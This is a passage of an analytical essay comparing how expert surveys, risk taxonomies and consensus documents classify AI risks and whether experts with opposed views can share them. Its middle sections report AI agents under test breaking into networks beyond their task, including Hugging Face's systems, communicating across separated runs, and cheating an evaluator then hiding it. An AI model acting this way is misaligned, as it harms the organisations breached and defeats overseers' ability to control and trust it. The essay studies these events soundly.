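Response rates were low, at about 10% for both Field's survey and the latest AI Impacts round, and 20% among the experts whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who care most about AI risk may be the most willing to answer. Their method could strengthen this effect, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know well, and someone who considers misalignment a confused idea is unlikely to list it as a speciality.

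Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes the difference to the kind of people who chose to attend.

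Selection can also work in the other direction. AI Impacts invites people who have published at six leading venues, where researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems now publish less often. Their absence could affect the results, because the academics Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than the researchers at those companies were.

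None of these researchers set out to survey the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*. Some contributors may have answered one of the anonymous surveys, but their replies can't be identified. The contributors may also differ from the people who did answer. For example, most of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics were generalist forecasters, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor. Rose Hadshar, who helped write the report, also co-wrote *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, so at least one of the report's writers knew how little eight weeks of debate had changed people's estimates.

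## Sorting studies and the incidents of 2026: whether cases fit one category

Surveys show how likely experts think each risk is, but not whether they would put the same case under the same heading. According to Star and Griesemer's theory, the headings can help opposed experts cooperate only if those experts sort cases the same way. Researchers have tested whether other schemes for classifying AI incidents produce this consistency. The events of July 2026 are a harder test, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

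### How the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The AI Risk Repository*, whose March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They code each risk by cause, intent and timing. The cause is a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. A risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The timing is before or after deployment. Each code also has an "other" option for risks that fit both answers or whose descriptions specify neither.

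| Code | Shares of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Cause | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Another 136 had too little information, and 87 were not risks, such as an item that said only "Governance - Regulation". They could not code the remaining 22 for other reasons, such as descriptions that were too broad.

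They did not compare their codes with the headings of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the codes for cause and intent match those headings fairly well.

| Cause and intent | Example | Closest place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | A fraudster clones a voice | Malicious use |
| AI, unintentional | A chatbot invents a legal precedent | Malfunctions (reliability) |
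| AI, intentional | A system evades oversight in order to achieve a goal | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Human, unintentional | A developer trains a model on unrepresentative data | No entry since the one on bias disappeared |
| Other | People lose skills because they rely on AI | Systemic risks |

The two entries under malfunctions have opposite codes for intent in the MIT scheme. The scheme therefore separates a chatbot's mistake from a capable system's pursuit of the wrong goal, while the report puts both in one category.

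The codes match systemic risks least well. An employer who replaces staff with AI does so on purpose and expects the job losses, so this case gets the same codes as fraud. To tell the two apart, a coder would also have to ask whether the act was wrongful and whether the harm came from one decision or from thousands. The 21% under "other" does not measure how common systemic risks are either, because it includes every risk whose cause was unclear.

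The published shares also can't show how many risks belong to each category. Malicious use requires both a human cause and intent. Since 38% of risks have a human cause and 35% are intentional, the share with both could be anywhere from zero to 35%.

Slattery and colleagues also sort the risks by type of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomains correspond to the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Misuse by malicious actors is one domain, and failures of AI systems are another. But the subdomain on dangerous capabilities, which they place among the failures, covers mass harm from malicious people as well as from misaligned or faulty systems. An AI model that can design a weapon is dangerous in all these ways, so coders who must choose one domain ignore some of them.

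Real incidents differ from the risks described in documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same codes to a public collection of reported incidents. In one version, 51% of the incidents were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. Of the 426 incidents in the malicious actors domain, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Journalists can report a scam once it has victims, but they seldom learn what goes wrong in a company's internal tests, so the 2% may well be too low.

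### How consistently people sort incidents

Two people who sort incidents will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this. *SoK* (2026), a paper on responses to cyberattacks, gives the formula as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose two people each use two categories equally often and agree on 80% of cases. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

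Kappa can be low even when coders agree on nearly everything. If most cases are obvious fraud and two coders each use that label 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44. Easy cases of malicious use are common in the incident records, so the raw percentage of agreement could make the categories seem clearer than they are.

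Coders can reach very high agreement when they have a narrow question and a good rulebook. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted technical failures at an AI service into four root causes, such as infrastructure and configuration. When researchers labelled 31 of the failures again, kappa was 0.89.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in how people measure AI systems into classes. An outside engineer who saw only the definitions and the descriptions of 20 incidents chose the same class as the author for all 20. The sample is small, and two people who agree on 86% of cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The engineer also marked four cases as ambiguous. In one, a chatbot invented legal citations, and the mechanism belonged to one class while the resulting legal liability belonged to another. Two coders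 can agree on such cases if they both classify by mechanism, but experts with opposed views of AI may not share that habit.

Coders find harm itself harder to classify. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people described five AI security incidents, and their scores on an agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about the type of harm. Two of the three knew much less about the subject than the third, so clearer guidelines might have helped. Guidelines would probably help less with disagreements between AGI sceptics and experts concerned about AI takeover, because both groups know the subject well.

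Even people who classify incidents consistently may not agree on which kinds matter most. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks in applications built on language models with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, and its uncertainty interval included zero. Experts ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the incident data.

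No known study tests the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*. A good one would ask sceptics and concerned experts to sort the same incidents, and would measure agreement before they discussed the cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) measured agreement before discussion for 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. The study would mainly look for a gap between the two groups. If each group agreed internally but the two put the same cases under different headings, the headings would not be a shared outline.

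### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks by giving them offensive security problems in a restricted environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

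The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers events between May and July in which agents went well beyond their task. The agents reached networks that were off limits and communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. People set the task but did not direct each step.

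The known damage was small. Hugging Face said publicly that the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, Scientific American reported. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". METR, one of two outside organisations that reviewed the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to establish every cause. METR's findings are therefore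 better evidence of how the agents behaved than of why OpenAI's precautions failed.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that the incidents at other companies had not caused significant damage either.

### The breach under each category

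The breach resembles malicious use in some ways, since OpenAI's staff deliberately set an offensive task and the result was a cyberattack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, found that most of the techniques were familiar from attacks by people. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to harm Hugging Face, so the case lacks the human wrongdoer that this category requires.

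The UN panel may have made it harder to separate malicious use from malfunctions. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports that the panel called the agents' own conduct malicious because their written reasoning identified actions as unauthorised before they took them. If an AI system can behave maliciously, malice no longer distinguishes the two categories, and a coder has to determine whether the malice was a person's or the system's.

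The breach fits better under malfunctions, because the agents exceeded their scope in ways that OpenAI neither expected nor wanted. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's distinction between random mistakes and actions that consistently serve a goal in conflict with the user's intentions. The panel treats the breach as a documented example of such a goal. That places it nearer to loss of control than to reliability, although OpenAI did stop the agents.

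The breach could be classed as a systemic risk because many organisations rely on Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered a popular model there could harm many of them at once. But the report's systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society, and this harm came from tests at one company. The breach fits the EU's sense of systemic risk more easily, since that concerns the capabilities of powerful models. A sceptic might also blame competition between AI companies for careless testing, but the 2026 edition has no entry for that.

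So "malfunctions" is the best single heading, and the report allows a case to belong to more than one category. The MIT codes are less flexible. A concerned expert would probably choose "AI" as the cause and "intentional" for intent, because the agents' actions served a goal. A sceptic who blames OpenAI's precautions would choose "human" and "unintentional". These two experts would disagree on both codes but could both write "malfunction". This is the best evidence so far for how a broad heading could help them share a text, and it also shows how much disagreement the heading can hide.

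### The UN panel and its two readings

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. He chose his senior advisers but not his colleagues on the panel. Even so, the panel's brief is not an independent check on a report that he also chairs.

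The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works under rules much like those of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy. Its brief on the breach, published on 21 September 2026, makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

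The press release for *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as any case where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is a lower bar than in the report's 2026 edition, where regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Someone could argue that OpenAI lost control of its agents for a few days under the panel's definition, but it did not under the report's. The panel does not claim that OpenAI lost control, and calls the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Still, two experts who agree on every fact could disagree about whether OpenAI lost control if one had read the brief and the other the report.

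The panel offers two interpretations of the breach. The one it calls the default is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Its more serious concern is that the way companies now train agents can give the agents goals of their own, leading them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

Both readings can be true. In the press release, Bengio says that control could be lost if an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in an environment that lets it do so. Overlooked security explains why the environment allowed it, and training explains the misaligned goal. The readings imply different ways to prevent a repeat. If poor security was the main problem, better isolation and monitoring should contain more capable agents too, but if training is the main problem, such measures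 may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

Members of the panel emphasise different parts of its brief. Bengio says the incident raises serious questions about how companies train agents. Qinghua Lu, who works on AI engineering, says that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already offer useful practices such as incident reporting and layered safeguards. She adds that these may not be enough for more capable agents, which is consistent with Bengio's concern.

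### How critics responded

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published on 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the second reading. They argue that the system "didn't fail at all", because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They want governments to hold the company liable instead of treating its conduct as a technical mystery.

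This is a serious problem for the idea that everyone can accept the heading "malfunctions". If the system did what OpenAI built it to do, the breach was not a malfunction. It was not malicious use either, since Tucker and colleagues accuse OpenAI of poor oversight and opportunism, not of planning an attack. The report has no heading for corporate misconduct. The breach would count as a malfunction if the term covered any behaviour a system's developers did not want, whatever caused it, but Tucker and colleagues object to describing the event this way because it moves the blame from the company to the model.

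Tucker and colleagues' account of the mechanism is surprisingly close to that of people who worry much more about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Both accounts say that strong pressure to succeed produced harmful shortcuts, but Astral Codex Ten calls the result misalignment, while Tucker and colleagues call it predictable engineering.

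Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's language. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning shows only which text was plausible given its training data and input, and is not evidence of intention. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise objects to descriptions of the agents as a civilisation capable of self-sacrifice.

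This is a good reason to doubt claims about what the agents wanted, but agents that hide their actions from an evaluator make the evaluation less trustworthy whether or not they intend anything. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* handles this better because it defines oversight evasion by observable behaviour and describes conduct as "consistent with" an aim. Tucker and colleagues might object less to a brief that kept strictly to such wording.

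Tucker and colleagues also object to a sentence that opposed experts should find easy to accept. The panel writes that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Bengio's interim edition reported opinion on loss of control in much the same way. Tucker and colleagues do not call the sentence false, but they describe its neutrality as "presumed" and argue that it helps to justify concern about the models when corporate liability would be reason enough to act. A sceptic can therefore accept an attributed statement as accurate and still object to where a document uses it.

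Tucker and colleagues' first complaint is that the panel chose this case at all. The brief covers only loss of control, whereas the International AI Safety Report groups it with familiar failures such as unreliable chatbots. If sceptics object more to loss of control when it is presented alone, that would support the view that the grouping helped experts agree. But Tucker and colleagues may dislike the report's grouping just as much, and they had no part in writing the brief.

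Their argument also predates the evidence. In July, Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticised the panel's preliminary report for losing sight of the people who design and deploy AI. Salvaggio approved of one sentence in the report, which called design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm.

### Whether the evidence narrowed the dispute

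The breach settled some factual questions. The Hugging Face agents were in a test, but they affected another company's real systems, and nobody had told them to. Sceptics could no longer say, as they could before 2026, that evasive behaviour appeared only in artificial laboratory set-ups. Tucker and colleagues accept that agents intruded on the company's systems but dispute the explanation.

Both of the panel's readings still had supporters, and sometimes the same person held both. Saxe, an outside expert interviewed by Scientific American, said that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He also expected people to look back on the breach as "an inflection point in AI safety". Writers at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, concluded that events were bearing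 out arguments that had once been theoretical. Like Tucker and colleagues, they found support for roughly what their side already believed.

This need not mean that anyone is ignoring evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic gives a catastrophic loss of control a 1% chance and a concerned expert gives it 20%. Both agree that a breach like this one is twice as likely in a world heading for such a catastrophe as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, the sceptic should move to about 2% and the concerned expert to about 33%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 19 to 31 percentage points.

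A sceptic who thinks weak security would make such a breach equally likely in both worlds should not change the estimate at all. The experts therefore disagree mainly about how strong the breach is as evidence, and they cannot settle that from the incident alone.

The Institute for Security and Technology counts the breach as unauthorised acquisition of resources, but OpenAI was able to halt the activity. The breach therefore also falls short of the event that Rosenberg and colleagues found most likely to bring the two sides closer, which required models that could avoid being switched off.

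A better test would vary one of Bengio's conditions at a time. If a company corrected the basic security failures, and agents trained in the same way then stayed within their limits, as did more capable successors, the first reading would gain support. If the successors concealed their actions and found new ways out despite sound security, the sceptics' position would be much harder to defend. Researchers could also keep the environment the same and change the training. If fewer agents then exceeded their scope, this would suggest that training was an important cause, although it would not show that security was adequate.

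## Other agreed documents: different divisions and the policy choices they expose

The *International AI Safety Report* has no heading that covers OpenAI's conduct, which critics blamed for the Hugging Face breach. Other writers have divided AI risks differently, and some of their categories fit the breach better. Experts with opposing views have also agreed on a text with no risk categories, so the report's three headings are at most one way to help such experts agree.

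### Forerunners of the three categories

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe how people might use AI to attack computer systems, physical targets and political life. They do not cover unintended harm, which they leave to AI safety researchers. They also exclude indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, and threats that arise when parties without malicious intent compete, such as a race in which developers neglect safety. They call these "real, important, and urgent" but beyond their scope. The subject they cover and the two they exclude look much like malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although nobody is known to have said that Bengio's team borrowed the division.

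Brundage and his co-authors held very different views of AI. Roman Yampolskiy has argued that nobody could control a superintelligent system, while Joanna Bryson has long argued that people should treat AI as a tool they own. Their report considers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so they did not have to settle that dispute.

One of the co-authors, Allan Dafoe, soon argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents was incomplete. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out that both categories focus on the last step before a harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. Many harms also have earlier, less direct causes. Europe's railways, for example, were not misused and ran as intended, but some historians think they contributed to the First World War because their interlocking timetables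 forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from AI is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the project. Better engineers might have helped, but the incentives would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend asking whether the risk would have been about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, the remedy is probably regulation, legal liability or an agreement between competitors.

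Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a way to look at any risk, including accidents and misuse, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* lists systemic risks as a third group of harms alongside malicious use and malfunctions. The report has an entry for job losses, one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural harm. The Uber crash, however, would count as a malfunction, and the pressure on the engineers would have no entry of its own. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that some structural risks are also accidents or misuse, and that a category defined by especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

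Negligence is also hard to place. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes the post to mean that much of the danger comes from events nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" removes blame more effectively than "accident" does. Sceptics who want to hold AI companies responsible might therefore prefer "malfunctions" to "systemic risks", as long as readers understand a malfunction as something a company should have prevented.

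### A separate category for rogue AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) divides risks by cause into four categories: malicious use, where somebody intends the harm; AI races, where competition produces it; organisational risks, where an organisation has an accident; and rogue AIs, where the cause lies inside the AI system.

Sceptics have to accept more to agree to this division than to agree to the heading "malfunctions". They have to accept that an AI system can come to pursue something its developers did not want, for reasons internal to the system, and that this differs enough from an ordinary accident to justify a separate category. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would attribute any such behaviour to the organisation that built or deployed it, and would have nothing to put under "rogue AIs". They could accept the category and consider it empty, but few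 people would want one of only four categories to be empty.

The first premise has become less controversial. Hendrycks and his co-authors include proxy gaming, where a system maximises a measure that only stands in for what people want, among the mechanisms that could lead to rogue AI. Tucker and colleagues reject the UN panel's talk of misaligned goals but still expect agents under pressure to take harmful shortcuts. The dispute is now mostly about whether such behaviour could defeat competent precautions.

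A four-way division would change how experts classify the Hugging Face breach. Tucker and colleagues could call it an organisational risk, a heading that the *International AI Safety Report* lacks. Bengio, who is concerned about how companies train agents, would lean towards rogue AI, and a critic of competition between companies could choose AI races. Experts who could all call the breach a "malfunction" would first have to argue about which heading to use. The report would be harder to write, but readers would learn from its table of contents what the experts disagree about.

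### Three collective texts

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research that its more than 100 contributors consider urgent. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists beliefs shared by both sides of the dispute over AGI.

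| | EU Code of Practice | Singapore Consensus | Joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Four specified risks, plus any others that companies identify | Four areas of research | Eleven agreed statements |
| Place of loss of control | One of the four specified risks | A topic under risk assessment, with related work under control | No heading, but several statements concern it |
| Participants | Independent chairs, with comments from companies, academics and civil society | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes | Kapoor, Narayanan, three authors of *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together |
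| Practical effect | Signatories take on duties | Advice on research funding and standards | Advice to policymakers |

### The EU Code and its duties

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and services built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs who drafted the safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

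The final Code's part on advanced models, as copied in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. None of these is a systemic risk as the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term. That report classifies loss of control as a malfunction and the closest equivalents of the other three as malicious use.

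Signatories must assess the probability and severity of each specified risk, though they may express the result in words. They must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory may continue to develop or sell a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it must explain why to the EU's AI Office. A company whose managers think a loss of control is close to impossible could still sign, but it would have to test for it.

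Signatories can agree to this procedure partly because the Code does not fix an acceptable level of risk. Each company sets and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could measure the same capability, get the same result and make opposite decisions about whether to proceed. This resembles the agreements that Sunstein found in courts, where people settle what to do next without agreeing on the underlying principle.

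The list was more contentious than one in a scientific report would be, because duties followed from it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had a fifth selected risk, large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final version, discrimination is only one of many examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. In March 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible for technology, argued against narrowing the definition in this way. It said that companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess any such risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

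Companies were a small share of those the drafters consulted. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, about 1,000 stakeholders attended the first plenary. Model providers made up 4% of them, and more than two-thirds were academics and other individual experts. But the chairs wrote the text, so attending the plenary is no better evidence that someone agreed with it than being on Bengio's list of contributors.

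Signatures are better evidence, since signatories accept duties. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign. Meta refused on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The duties on loss of control were therefore evidently not its reason for leaving the other chapters unsigned. Companies also had a practical reason to sign, since the Code gives them a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. Their signatures show that they are willing to accept the list, but are weak evidence of how dangerous they think each risk is.

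### The Singapore Consensus and its research tasks

Casper and Mindermann organise the Singapore Consensus by what researchers need to do: assess risks, develop trustworthy systems, control those systems in use and help society withstand failures. The last task became a separate area in 2026, after growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

Loss of control appears under more than one task. Researchers need ways to assess the risk (the first area) and to control highly capable systems (the third). Someone developing a test that models cannot recognise as a test does not have to decide whether evading oversight is a malfunction. An accompanying guide for policymakers lists loss of control beside child safety, mental health and the reliability of AI agents. The experts whom the narrower *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 served worst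 might find more of their concerns here.

The contributors include people from competing American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann argue that much safety research is in everyone's interest because the parties can share it with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This can explain why rivals agree. The Consensus is weaker evidence of agreement between AGI sceptics and experts concerned about AI takeover, because neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is among the contributors. It is also not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, since Bengio and Russell sat on the steering committee and Casper and Mindermann describe the Consensus as a complement to the report.

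### Common ground between the rival authors

Kapoor and colleagues' joint text is the closest to a direct test of what opposed experts can agree on. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where three of those involved spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Any of them could have refused to sign it, so it is better evidence of agreement than a report whose chair has the final say.

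They agree largely by limiting how far ahead they look. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They all expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology before strong AGI, but expect the consequences to be far from normal if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. In November 2025, the three median forecasts for strong AGI on the *AI 2027* side were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

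In the joint text, Kapoor and colleagues usually state what both sides accept and then explain where they disagree. All of them agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. The *AI 2027* team shares Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in controls other than alignment for weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A policymaker can see both the shared advice and when one side would no longer think it sufficient.

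They also recommend that frontier developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training, and that governments develop the expertise to follow the industry. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They agree that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret, but disagree about whether automated AI research would produce an explosion in capabilities.

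The joint text makes recommendations and does not use the three categories, which weakens two explanations for the agreement behind the *International AI Safety Report*. However, it came from a handful of people who had chosen to look for common ground and could negotiate every sentence. Over 100 contributors with different specialities cannot easily do that. Headings may help a large group divide up the work even if a small group can manage without them.

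Agreement between opponents does not make a claim true. Kapoor and colleagues all expected that AI would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Eight months later, agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing each step. The forecast does not define "long periods", so the break-in may not refute it, but it does make the forecast less certain than the two sides' agreement suggested.

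### Resilience or restriction

The joint text says much less about whether governments should restrict access to dangerous AI. It says that AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks and other threats. It does not recommend deploying AI everywhere as fast as possible, or say who should be able to obtain the most capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience first because they claim that restriction would not last, as rivals would soon catch up. In their original essay, they add that trying to restrict AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so a fault in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it. It would also hurt defenders, who need capable tools to find weaknesses before attackers do.

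They would rather put defences where an attack arrives. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check it for signs of a scam, whichever model wrote it. Such investments would still be useful if AI progressed more slowly than expected, and governments could adjust them as they learned from failures.

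People who favour restriction worry that resilience would come too late for some attacks. Nobody can easily recall an engineered virus in the way a company can repair software after an intrusion. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend limiting access to the most dangerous AI systems. Brundage and colleagues had already suggested exploring pre-publication risk assessments and central licensing, in which users reach a system through a provider that controls access. Experts concerned about AI takeover have another reason to favour restriction, because a society becomes resilient largely by learning from its mistakes and might not get the chance to learn from a loss of control.

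The two policies can be combined. Casper and Mindermann call for both better safeguards in models and work to help society withstand misuse. A government could give security researchers early access to a powerful model and delay its wider release. The case for restriction is strongest when a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies most to restrictions that also keep the model from defenders.

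### One decision: releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and change the model. According to Casper and Mindermann, models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Users can remove the safeguards relatively easily, and the developer cannot undo the release.

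Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and all its advisers accept the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*. To assess the risk of malicious use, the advisers need to know the model's uplift, the extra ability it gives attackers compared with the tools they already have. They also need to know how soon a rival would publish something similar if the company delayed, and who could use the company's model in the meantime.

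In an example with invented figures, attackers do 10 units of harm each month that the model is public, until defenders have had access to it for eight months. A rival will publish an equivalent model in six months. Each month of delay deprives the public of 5 units of benefit.

| Decision | Harm from attacks | Benefits lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait six months and give defenders early access | 20 | 30 | 50 |
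| Wait six months without giving defenders access | 80 | 30 | 110 |

Whether the company should wait depends on how long the delay lasts and who has access during it. If the rival needed only one month, the figure for waiting and giving defenders early access would be 75, only slightly lower than for publishing at once. Advocates of restriction expect something like the second row. Narayanan and Kapoor expect short delays and fear that many defenders, such as small hospitals, would not get access. Both sides can agree that cyberattacks are malicious use and still disagree about what the company should do.

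The advisers would also disagree about loss of control. A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but cannot shut down every copy that people have downloaded. An expert worried about AI takeover would see this as a strong reason to keep the weights private. A sceptic might answer that more researchers could examine a public model for faults, and that users can still limit what each copy is allowed to do. The joint text's advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned applies here, but after a release, everyone who runs a copy would have to follow it.

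Under systemic risks, one of the main arguments for release is that it makes society less dependent on a few companies. Since the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* no longer has an entry on market concentration, advisers who worked only from its list of eight risks could overlook this argument. The categories remind advisers of some considerations but do not show how to weigh them.

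The EU Code leaves the decision to companies as well. It gives initially withholding a model's weights as an example of a safety measure, and requires companies to take their release strategy into account. It also exempts a model from its rules against theft if a more capable model's weights are already public. This exemption reflects a limited version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since there is little point in guarding a capability that anyone can download. But it does not apply to the most advanced models, and the company has to decide whether the risk of releasing them is acceptable.

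### Whether a shared list still helps

Defenders of the three categories could reply that a list of risks can be useful without settling policy. Governments and companies can use it to decide what to measure, and the results may eventually narrow the dispute. The EU Code offers some support for this, because companies that sign it have to look for the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, whatever their managers believe, and report what they find to the AI Office. Sceptics would have to explain test results showing that models kept evading oversight despite better safeguards, and concerned experts would have to explain results showing the opposite.

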